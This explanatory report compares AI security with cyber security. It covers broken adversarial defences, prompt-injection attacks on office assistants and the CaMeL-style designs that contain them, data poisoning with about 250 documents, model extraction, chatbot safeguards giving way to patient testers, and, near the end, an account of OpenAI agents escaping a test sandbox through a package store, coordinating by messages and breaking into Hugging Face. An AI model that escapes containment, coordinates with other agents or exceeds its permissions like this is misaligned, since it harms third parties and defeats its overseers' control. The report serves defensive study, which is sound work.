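Other attempts to break published defences had similar results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples before the 2018 study. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models, most of which were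 originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

Researchers may choose to test defences that they expect to break, so these counts don't show that nearly every defence fails. The 2018 study is the best evidence because it covered every paper of its kind accepted at one conference, except two defences with mathematical proofs and one that made a weaker claim. Carlini also took part in all four efforts, so a small group of specialists produced most of this record. But the 2018 team published its code, so anyone who doubts its results can run the attacks.

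This experience is hard to turn into a standard test. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of the gradient flaw and cautioned that the list might not catch every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers began to treat a defence without the five signs as free of the flaw, although some flawed defences don't show them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own attack. A government that certified AI products with a fixed list of attacks could therefore approve products that are vulnerable to attacks not on the list.

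Some defences do withstand attack. Adversarial training has held up for years, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that it works poorly with larger models, protects only against the kind of attack used in training and makes models less accurate on ordinary images. Other methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

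### Do real attackers work like this?

Musser and colleagues' complaint about attackers who can edit individual pixels is part of a wider criticism that academic researchers defend against attackers who don't exist. Practitioners at a research seminar in July 2022 summed up their own experience as "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues later searched the AI Incident Database for incidents in which someone had used gradients, or adversarial examples of any kind, and found none.

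Apruzzese and colleagues also got data from a cyber security company whose software detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined 100 pages that seemed to be deliberate attempts at evasion and found methods that criminals had used for decades, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

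This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that criminals never use sophisticated ones. The sample came from pages on which the detector had low confidence, so it might have missed pages where a criminal had used gradients well enough to get a confident classification of harmless. In a presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

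Their description of Facebook's spam detection gives another reason to doubt laboratory tests. The system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attackers who send large numbers of messages. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't immediately find out whether an attempt worked. A researcher who attacks only the deep learning model at the bottom therefore has a much easier job. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note more generally that academics often study a model on its own, while companies use it as one part of a larger system.

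Physical attacks are harder still. In *Adversarial AI*, Hinton (2023), a British Army officer, discusses coloured patches that could hide military aircraft from image recognition software. He points out that most researchers had only pasted the patches onto still images. In an experiment with video, AI models still identified a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds despite patches in its camouflage paint, which was often enough to track it. The researchers concluded that an effective patch would have to be as large as a football field, so it would only suit valuable objects that stay in one place.

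*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE's collection, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would have a motive to carry out such attacks maliciously. The criticism continues in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which argues that outsiders can't see the gradients of the models that watch company networks for intruders, and that most defences against gradient attacks on these models use a lot of resources and achieve little.

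Carlini and colleagues had admitted in 2019 that the pixel attacker was unrealistic, but argued that a defence that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That claim seems too strong. Someone with a sticker can make a large change to one part of an image but can't make a tiny change everywhere, so neither attacker can do everything the other can. Hinton's moving vehicle suggests that a model can fail in the laboratory and still work well enough in the field.

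Worst-case tests are useful because they find a system's limits before criminals do. A method that needs a specialist today may be a free program in a few years, and a company can't quickly replace a defence built into thousands of products. In 2023, when officials could cite no comparable crime, researchers got Bing Chat to extract a user's personal information. Attackers' access to gradients depends on the product. They usually can't see the gradients of a company's private network monitor, but anyone can download an openly published language model and calculate as many gradients as they like.

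So the critics are probably right about what an ordinary firm should fix this year. If criminals get past its phishing detector by stretching logos, the firm should deal with stretched logos first, even if the fix would fail against an expert. But a researcher who claims that a defence is secure is claiming that it would withstand an expert too, and should test it against the attacks an expert would use.

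Some of the people who break defences agree with much of the criticism. In a talk on attacks that matter, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems and to look for little-studied assumptions that hold in practice. Another approach is to watch how real attackers behave. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents that the company set up to do this. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it would help if independent researchers ran decoys too.

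### Testing inside companies

Companies were slow to use this research. Anderson (2021) said in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years, yet almost 90 percent of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey said they weren't equipped to protect their models. The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of respondents. In a survey of 30 organisations, for example, three different answers would change it by ten points. It also measures how prepared organisations felt, not whether anyone had attacked them.

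Companies now mainly use red-teaming, in which people act as attackers against their own organisation's systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 such operations at Microsoft between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft's team starts with the harm an attacker could cause and works backwards to how the attacker could cause it. The same language model may need much more testing in a product that summarises patients' records than in one that helps people write stories.

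Microsoft's team found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when a tester typed the request, but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as text in an image. In another operation, the team used prompts written by hand to combine several weaknesses in a product and extract private user data. A test of the model alone might have missed this attack, because it also depended on the code around the model.

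Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming, which can discover new kinds of harm, from benchmarking, which measures kinds that the benchmark's designers already knew about. For example, when models became more persuasive, their team connected one to speech software to test whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish. The team uses automated tools to test more widely but considers human judgement crucial. Nasr and colleagues likewise report that skilled people still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss. Against image classifiers, however, simple programs are better attackers than any person.

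Outsiders often can't tell what testers did in a red-teaming exercise, a problem that adaptive tests in published papers mostly avoid. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) found no settled meaning for the term and warned that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company could truthfully say that it had red-teamed a product after two employees spent an afternoon typing prompts into it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the experts consulted ranked specifications for rigorous red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness among all proposals.

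Like a sound academic test, a useful report would state the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, along with the worst result and its cost. Without these details, a customer can't interpret a favorable result. If a red team spends two weeks on an AI office assistant and finds nothing, the customer knows only that those people failed in two weeks. A more skilled attacker with six months and a copy of the model might succeed.

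## Which cyber security designs and procedures carry over to AI systems?

Most cyber security designs and procedures carry over to AI systems in some form, and the ones that carry over best don't depend on the model behaving well. A firm can restrict what its AI office assistant can do, protect the model's weights and plan for a break-in without knowing why the model follows instructions in a stranger's email. Procedures built around patches need more change, because developers usually can't patch a model.

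### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions that its job requires. Engineers can usually set an ordinary program's permissions once, because it does the same job every day. An AI assistant's job changes with every request, so it needs permission to send email when an employee asks for a reply, but not when the employee asks for a summary.

Progent, a defence described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), derives a new set of permissions from each user request, then blocks any later tool use that exceeds them. If an employee asks for a summary of unread mail, Progent could allow the assistant to read mail but not send it. A planted instruction to forward a contract would then fail even if the model tried to follow it.

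This protection fails when the request itself needs the dangerous permission. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. If the sandbox allows email, an injected prompt can still make the program send out secrets in a plausible-looking message. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival system, tested Progent. With Progent, the agent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks, and at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeded.

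### Rebuilding the office assistant

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and its collaborators that controls where information can flow.

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to send Priya the contract that Chris mentions in his latest email. Chris's email quotes a stranger's message, which contains a hidden instruction to send the contract to an outside address. An ordinary assistant reads the whole email and may follow the hidden instruction.

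CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first, the planner, sees the employee's request but never the email. It writes a short program:

```
message  = latest_email(sender="Chris")
filename = ask_quarantined("Which contract does this mention?", message)
contract = open_file(filename)
send_email(to="Priya", attachment=contract)
```

The other model is quarantined. It reads the email and answers the question in the second line, but it has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the four lines in order and stores the answer under `filename` without showing it to the planner.

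The planner finished its program before any model read the email, so the hidden line can't add a fifth step. A parameterised query protects a database in the same way, by keeping instructions separate from data. CaMeL builds that boundary around the language model rather than inside it, so the quarantined model can remain as susceptible to injected instructions as before.

The stranger can still corrupt the answer. The hidden line might persuade the quarantined model to reply "payroll", and the program would then send Priya the payroll file. To prevent this, CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a policy, such as a rule that the recipient must be allowed to read the attachment. Priya isn't allowed to read the payroll file, so the interpreter doesn't send it.

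The same checks can also block honest requests. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and messages him about a meeting. A policy that requires recipients to come from a trusted source rejects the plan, because anyone in the channel could have posted a false address for Bob.

### What does the protection cost?

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accordingly calls CaMeL's performance comparable, but later tests are much less favourable.

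In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with CaMeL's policies switched on and off. Nikolaou and colleagues, who are extending CaMeL, ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks with a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. *SecureClaw* also covers all 97.

| Test | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, all tasks | 77% | 84% with no defence |
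| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks | 51% | 53% with their extension |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | 37.5% | 67–71% with CaMeL's policies off |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |

Some of the gap comes from the choice of model and from the adapters that connect CaMeL to the benchmark. The SecureClaw team and Garby's team also had rival systems to promote, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. But the policies clearly matter. In Garby and colleagues' test, they cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL and the extension both blocked 17 tasks even though there was no attack.

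Related designs have the same problem. FIDES is another system that tracks information flow. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that an agent completed 33 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under the FIDES policy and 84 percent with only the benchmark's built-in defence. Under a looser policy, based on where each piece of data came from, the agent completed 62.5 percent.

Separating the two models also makes some tasks fail, because the planner has to write its program without seeing what the tools will return. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with no policies in multi-agent systems. The task completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower than in the same systems without CaMeL. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better models may well reduce it further, but they can't do much when a policy forbids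 what the user asked for.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, deals with such cases by letting the planner mark in advance which untrusted data the program may act on. Randori first runs the program in a simulated bank, where mistakes do no harm. It completed between 65 and 75 percent of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 runs that were attacked. Of the systems here, it has the best published combination of safety and usefulness, but it was tested on only 16 tasks, all involving one bank account.

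### Gaps around the edges

A system that tracks information has to track all of it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose track of a secret when a program skips a step. For example, a program might set a note to "rich" and change it to "poor" if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret, and a later step can send it to anyone. Cyber security researchers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues prevent it with an interpreter whose rules they proved correct by machine.

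Protection can also fail when agents give each other orders. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applications. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent did not obey the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into an order to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the entire order as trusted and added an email to the outsider.

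The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends orders and data through separate channels, and the receiving planner sees only the orders. The average success rate of attacks was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. However, the tests used fixed attacks, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without CaMeL. The argument that untrusted text can't reach a planner is stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL, because it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is.

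Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for everything that might appear. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer them, for example by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement so that the agent clicked through to the attacker's website. The click was part of the approved plan, which told the agent to deal with cookie notices.

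Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the planner's program before it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only while the program is running, such as who has access to a shared file.

### Protecting the weights

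Model weights are stored in files, so the usual ways of protecting valuable files apply. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommends keeping few copies, on closely monitored systems, and reducing the number of people with access. It also defines five security levels by the attacks each should stop, from those by amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

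The size of a model's weights helps the defender. A password fits in a text message, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in under two minutes over a fast internal network that carries 10 gigabytes per second. If the only connection out of that network carries one megabyte per second, the theft takes almost 12 days, which gives a monitoring team a fair chance of noticing.

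Encryption protects a model's weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read, and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program is running there. The model owner's server checks the attestation before it releases the key, and the weights are decrypted only inside the protected area.

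The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all proposals. Cloud companies and chip makers already sell it, but it is harder to use for AI. A large model runs on many chips that must exchange data quickly, and different manufacturers' chips have no common format for attestations. Gekker and colleagues say a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and working products. Most current work protects models only while they answer users, although the training process contains equally valuable secrets.

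Specialised tamper-resistant hardware for weights ranked eighth. Banks already keep encryption keys in such devices, but a key is tiny and needs little computation, while a device for weights would have to hold and run an entire model.

These rankings show what experts want, and no published trial shows how often the measures stop thieves. Nevo and Lahav also helped lead the 2026 agenda, so it isn't independent confirmation of RAND's earlier advice. Even if the file were perfectly protected, a customer could still ask the model many questions and train an imitation on its answers.

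### Supply chain

Most firms download or rent AI models rather than train their own, much as they use software libraries written by others. An attacker who tampers with a popular model could reach everyone who uses it.

Digital signatures carry over to AI models almost unchanged. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it, and the customer recalculates the fingerprint after downloading and checks that the two match. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. But a signature shows only who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not reveal a backdoor planted during training, before the publisher signed the file.

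A customer who is suspicious of an ordinary software library can read its source code and rebuild it, but nobody can find a backdoor in a model by reading its weights, and retraining a large model to compare the results would cost far too much. An inventory of components, which for ordinary software lists the libraries in a product, therefore also has to list a model's training data and any earlier model it was built from. Musser and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was no standard way to track models and datasets, so nobody could tell how widely a vulnerable one had spread.

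Customers can also test a model before using it, but many don't. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37 percent of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them.

There is little research on which of these measures work. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed publications since 2020 for the British government. The team, led by the University of Greenwich, screened 14,561 academic records and found 43 that met its criteria. It also examined 172 documents from security agencies, standards bodies and similar organisations.

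Searches for systematic reviews usually return many irrelevant papers, so the number of papers kept, 43, is more informative than its ratio to the 14,561 found, especially since the 43 cover open-source software as well as AI. The team found the evidence particularly limited on the upstream governance of open-source AI, meaning who controls what goes into a model before others download it.

### Identifying and scoring flaws

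Cyber security teams give each known flaw a CVE identifier, score its severity and coordinate its repair. Participants in a workshop summarised by Musser and colleagues saw no need for a separate set of procedures for AI flaws, but they warned against making existing security teams handle these flaws without giving the teams extra training and resources.

The identifier works best for flaws in the software around a model, because that software has numbered versions. Severity scores need more thought. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can reach it and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, a prompt injection that anyone can send by email and that works without any action by the employee scores 5.3 if the assistant can leak only a few minor details, 7.5 if it can leak everything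 and 9.1 if it can also alter everything.

The same weakness in the same model can be rated moderate at one firm and critical at another. This is reasonable, and it rewards firms that apply least privilege. But the score doesn't account for how often an attack works. A buffer overflow may succeed every time, while a prompt injection may succeed once in a hundred attempts, or almost always after the attacker has practised.

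### Should anyone publish a flaw that nobody can patch?

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the developer prepares a patch, and both then publish. Customers learn that they need to install the patch, and the developer has a reason to hurry because publication is coming. If there is no patch, publication may help attackers more than customers.

The workshop participants disagreed about how much to reveal. They widely supported telling people when an AI system influences a decision about, for example, their credit or housing, and many wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs between security and performance. But many also opposed telling the public about every vulnerability.

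The case for secrecy depends on two quantities. Let *q* be the chance that attackers discover the flaw without help, and *m* the share of customers who would protect themselves after a public warning. If the flaw stays secret, the expected share of customers exposed to attack is *q*. If someone publishes it, attackers certainly know, and the exposed share is 1 − *m*. Publication is better when:

1 − *m* < *q*

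Suppose attackers have a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw themselves, so that secrecy exposes 30 percent of customers on average. If 80 percent of customers respond to a published warning by making a person approve every outgoing attachment, publication leaves 20 percent exposed and is better. If only half respond, it leaves 50 percent exposed and secrecy is better. A patch raises *m*, the share of customers who protect themselves, which is why publication usually makes sense for ordinary software.

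The calculation is crude because it ignores the pressure that publication puts on developers and treats *q* as fixed. In practice, *q* rises with time, and it's probably high for language models, since attackers can train other models to search for prompts that work. In most cases, that favours publishing at least a warning and the available countermeasures. Researchers can often withhold the exact text of a working attack, which customers don't need in order to protect themselves.

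Private sharing is another option. Several workshop participants from industry and government said that they would benefit from regular exchanges about attacks but that no network for this existed.

Researchers also need to know that they won't be prosecuted. The main American anti-hacking law applies largely to unauthorised access, and it is unclear whether it covers attacks on AI that don't require such access, such as sending an AI assistant a cleverly worded email. Companies can remove much of this legal risk by inviting outsiders to test their products. Musser and colleagues advised against a new law on hacking AI, partly because it could easily cover too much.

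### Responding to an incident

If a firm discovers that its AI assistant has sent a contract to a stranger, it can start as it would with an ordinary breach, by withdrawing the assistant's permission to send email, finding out what else was leaked and warning the people affected. To find the cause, investigators need a record of everything the assistant read as well as everything it did, because the attack may be one line in an old email. The usual last step, removing the flaw, may be impossible, in which case the firm has to decide whether to restore the permission with extra checks or do without it.

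Security measures can also interfere with each other. A protected area that hides model weights from a thief also hides them from investigators. Gekker and colleagues list uncertainty about how to handle incidents under these conditions among the obstacles to confidential computing. The experts they consulted ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third in cost-effectiveness.

### The British code and the European standard

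Standards turn such measures into a checklist for firms. The British government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles that cover everything from design to the disposal of old models. Most of them, such as tracking assets, securing the supply chain and monitoring behaviour, would suit ordinary software too. Under the principles specific to AI, developers should document their data, models and prompts, and treat a major update as a new model that needs fresh security tests. The rule on updates makes sense because a defence that works on one version may fail on the next.

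In the consultation before publication, 80 percent of respondents supported the British government's plan to issue a voluntary code and use it as the basis for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, then published technical specification TS 104 223, based on the code, followed by a full European standard, EN 304 223. Customers in many countries can now write the standard into contracts.

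The consultation measured support for the code among people who chose to reply, but did not test whether the code prevents attacks. It is also difficult to check whether firms follow the code. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells security audits, say that regulators and organisations lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards in general. Musser and colleagues had already urged governments to provide test beds or make audits possible, as well as writing standards.

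### What containment can't do

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. The agent did what the user had asked. A policy strict enough to block the attack would also have blocked the genuine payment. Garby and colleagues report that, in evaluations, four separate systems failed to stop the same few kinds of attack, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

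These designs limit what a model's output can do, but they don't ensure that the output is correct. Suppose an employee asks the rebuilt assistant when a contract expires, and a hidden line in the document makes the quarantined model answer June instead of May. Every check passes because the assistant sends nothing to a stranger and opens no forbidden file, but the employee gets the wrong date and misses the deadline.

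## What does AI security research ask that cyber security research did not?

The new questions in AI security arise mostly because the owner of a model can't list what the model has learned, and because an AI agent can break the rules without any outsider telling it to. Cyber security researchers have studied related problems for decades, including stolen secrets and disloyal employees, but they have usually assumed that the owner knows what a system contains and that the attacker is a person.

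### How much poisoned data is enough?

An attacker may be able to plant a trigger phrase in a future language model just by putting poisoned documents on the web and waiting for a developer to collect them. Researchers want to know how many documents this takes, and whether someone with the training data, the finished model or both could detect the tampering.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. If the attacker had needed a fixed percentage, the largest dataset would have required about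 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

If each poisoned document is 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them make up 0.004 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.0001 percent of the largest. An auditor reading random documents from the largest would need to read about 3.1 million to have a 95 percent chance of encountering a poisoned one. At one document a minute, that would take one person about 26 years of work. A computer could read them faster, but both the auditor and the computer would have difficulty recognising a poisoned document, because almost any phrase can serve as the trigger.

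The behaviour planted in the main experiments was mild, since the models only wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase. More complicated behaviour might take more documents to plant, and the leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights. Still, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that adapts a finished model to a task, so the result doesn't depend on one stage of training.

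Cyber security researchers detect tampering by comparing a file with a trusted original. Text collected from the web has no such original, and a developer who signs the dataset may be signing poisoned documents along with the rest. Nobody can currently certify that a large dataset from the web is free of them, but filters can make poisoning harder. If a filter removes 90 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed to plant 250 must plant about 2,500.

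### What do a model's answers give away?

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, which can reveal other private information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a man's record was used reveals his diagnosis. Many of these attacks use the model's loss, which tends to be lower on training examples than on similar text that is new to the model. The attacker guesses that any record with a loss below a chosen threshold was in the training data.

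The strongest known protection is differential privacy, in which the developer adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. In its simplest form, it guarantees that including a record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^*ε*, where the developer chooses *ε*. It follows that:

hit rate ≤ *e*^*ε* × false alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly identifies as members. If *ε* is 1 and the false alarm rate is 1 percent, the attacker can identify at most 2.7 percent of the members. If *ε* is 8, the formula gives a limit of almost 3,000 percent, which rules nothing out because the hit rate can't exceed 100 percent. A smaller *ε* requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also covers only one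 record at a time, so it does little to protect a secret that appears in a thousand different emails.

Language models can also repeat training text word for word. In 2021, researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including some that contained people's names and contact details.

Model extraction copies the model rather than its data. Suppose a lender's model calculates a score as *a* × income + *b* × age + *c*. Someone who submits three suitably different applications gets three equations and can solve them for *a*, *b* and *c*. A language model has far too many weights to recover this way, so attackers usually train an imitation on its answers. In 2024, however, researchers recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries.

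Access controls don't prevent these attacks, because the user has permission to send every query. Database researchers dealt with a simpler version in the 1970s. A clerk who is allowed to see only totals can ask for the combined pay of ten employees, then for the combined pay of the nine who aren't Priya, and subtract to find Priya's salary. The database's owner can work out which totals reveal which salary, but nobody can do the same for a language model's answers. Limiting queries slows extraction, but a firm that uses the model to summarise a million customer emails every month may look much like someone copying the model.

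### Can a model forget, and can its owner retire it?

A shop can delete a customer's address by removing a row from its database, but a model trained on the address has no such row. Researchers call the attempt to remove such information "machine unlearning". Its strict goal is a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained without the customer's data.

Retraining from scratch meets this goal but takes about as much computation as the original training. Another method is to split the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their outputs. A deletion then requires retraining only one of the 20 models, which is about 5 percent of the work. This method suits simple classifiers much better than language models, which lose a lot of ability if each trains on only a twentieth of the data.

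Developers of language models therefore tend to use approximate methods, such as further training that raises the loss on the unwanted text. The result is hard to check, because a model that no longer stores an address and a model that has only been trained not to output it will both pass a simple test. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed information with a little extra training, and sometimes just by storing the weights at lower precision. A tester can show that particular attempts to recover the address failed, but not that every attempt would fail.

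Retiring a whole model can be hard too, even though its weights are files, because other versions may still be in use. OpenAI had to retire a model quickly after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In a technical report the following month, OpenAI said it had shut down all reported work with the model's family by 23 July and locked away the weights. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. It also stopped work on models derived from the retired model.

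When a firm retires an ordinary server, it looks for copies and cancels passwords. The same steps apply to retiring an AI model, but the model may also have written training data for other models, which could then inherit some of its behaviour. Material it left behind can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in a shared service, and used them to regain administrator access.

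Restricting access to a model also makes it harder to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. They couldn't send questions to the retired model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

### What if the user has permission and the answer is the harm?

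A customer who logs in to a chatbot and asks for help planning an attack has passed every access control check. The developer still has to decide which answers to refuse, although the same facts may help both a terrorist and an engineer protecting a power station.

Current safeguards are not very reliable against a patient user. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that all four refused at first but within 12 hours gave information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the test had used an older version of ChatGPT. The results don't show how much more the chatbots gave the testers than they could have found with a search engine, which matters a lot for judging the danger.

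Stricter filters would block more honest people. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 99 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of honest ones. Out of 10 million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and about 100,000 honest ones. Even if the filter blocked a hundred times fewer honest requests, it would still block about ten of them for every malicious one.

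When Wijk and colleagues used an OpenAI model to analyse records of the attack on Hugging Face, the model's filters against cyber attacks hindered their work until OpenAI switched them off for the team. Hugging Face's staff used openly published models to decipher the attackers' encrypted material, according to their account in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

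Openly published weights help defenders, but they also remove most of the developer's control. The developer's filters run on its own servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Cyber security usually fixes faulty software with an update, which works because the people running the software want the fix, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install an update.

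The most useful precautions come before a model's weights are published. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or have testers try to remove the model's refusals by retraining it and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. After publication, governments can still restrict the physical materials that an attack needs and protect the likely targets. These later measures may make the model less useful to an attacker, though they don't make the model itself safer.

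### Who is responsible when an agent obeys a stranger?

Cyber security systems check who is making a request and what that person may do, but these checks don't record whose wishes the action carried out. For example, a stranger's email might get an office's AI assistant to send out a contract. The mail server would log the contract as sent from an employee's account, even though the employee never asked for that and the stranger never logged in. Designs that track where each piece of text came from, such as CaMeL, can supply some of the missing record, but only within the system they protect.

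The record gets worse when agents interact with each other. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credentials for a shared service, so the credentials alone couldn't show which agent had done what. During the Hugging Face attack, agents gave each other assignments on an improvised message board, and Wijk and colleagues think some may have taken these as instructions. At least 19 agents set up cryptographic signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages in total. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had authority to give orders, because no person had given it any.

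The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among all proposals. The frameworks would let an organisation grant each agent narrow permissions and audit how the agent used them. The audit could show what an agent did and under which permission, but who pays would still depend on a court ruling or a contract.

American politicians disagree about whether AI developers should be liable for harm their products cause. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Republican senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The White House and the industry prefer voluntary commitments, and the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

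Product liability has one clear advantage here because an injured party usually doesn't have to prove intent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

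But liability is easy to assign in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their tasks. With an office assistant, one company may train the model and another may build the product, while the customer's staff choose the permissions. Hawley suggests that the companies that "built and deployed" an agent should pay, but that doesn't settle how to divide the cost between them. One reasonable rule would charge whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply. That might be the customer if it gave the assistant access to files the assistant never needed, or the developer if it hid a known weakness.

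### What if the AI system is the attacker?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block help with cyber attacks, to measure the models' full ability.

Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. Agents needed software packages, which OpenAI let them fetch from an internal store. Network controls were supposed to block all other connections.

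The store was the weak point. Agents used it to leave messages for each other, and by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it they reached the internet. They then found other people's login details, which someone had left exposed online, and used them to help break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training begin finding and answering each other's notes in the store |
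| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and around this time an internal team notices some disallowed access |
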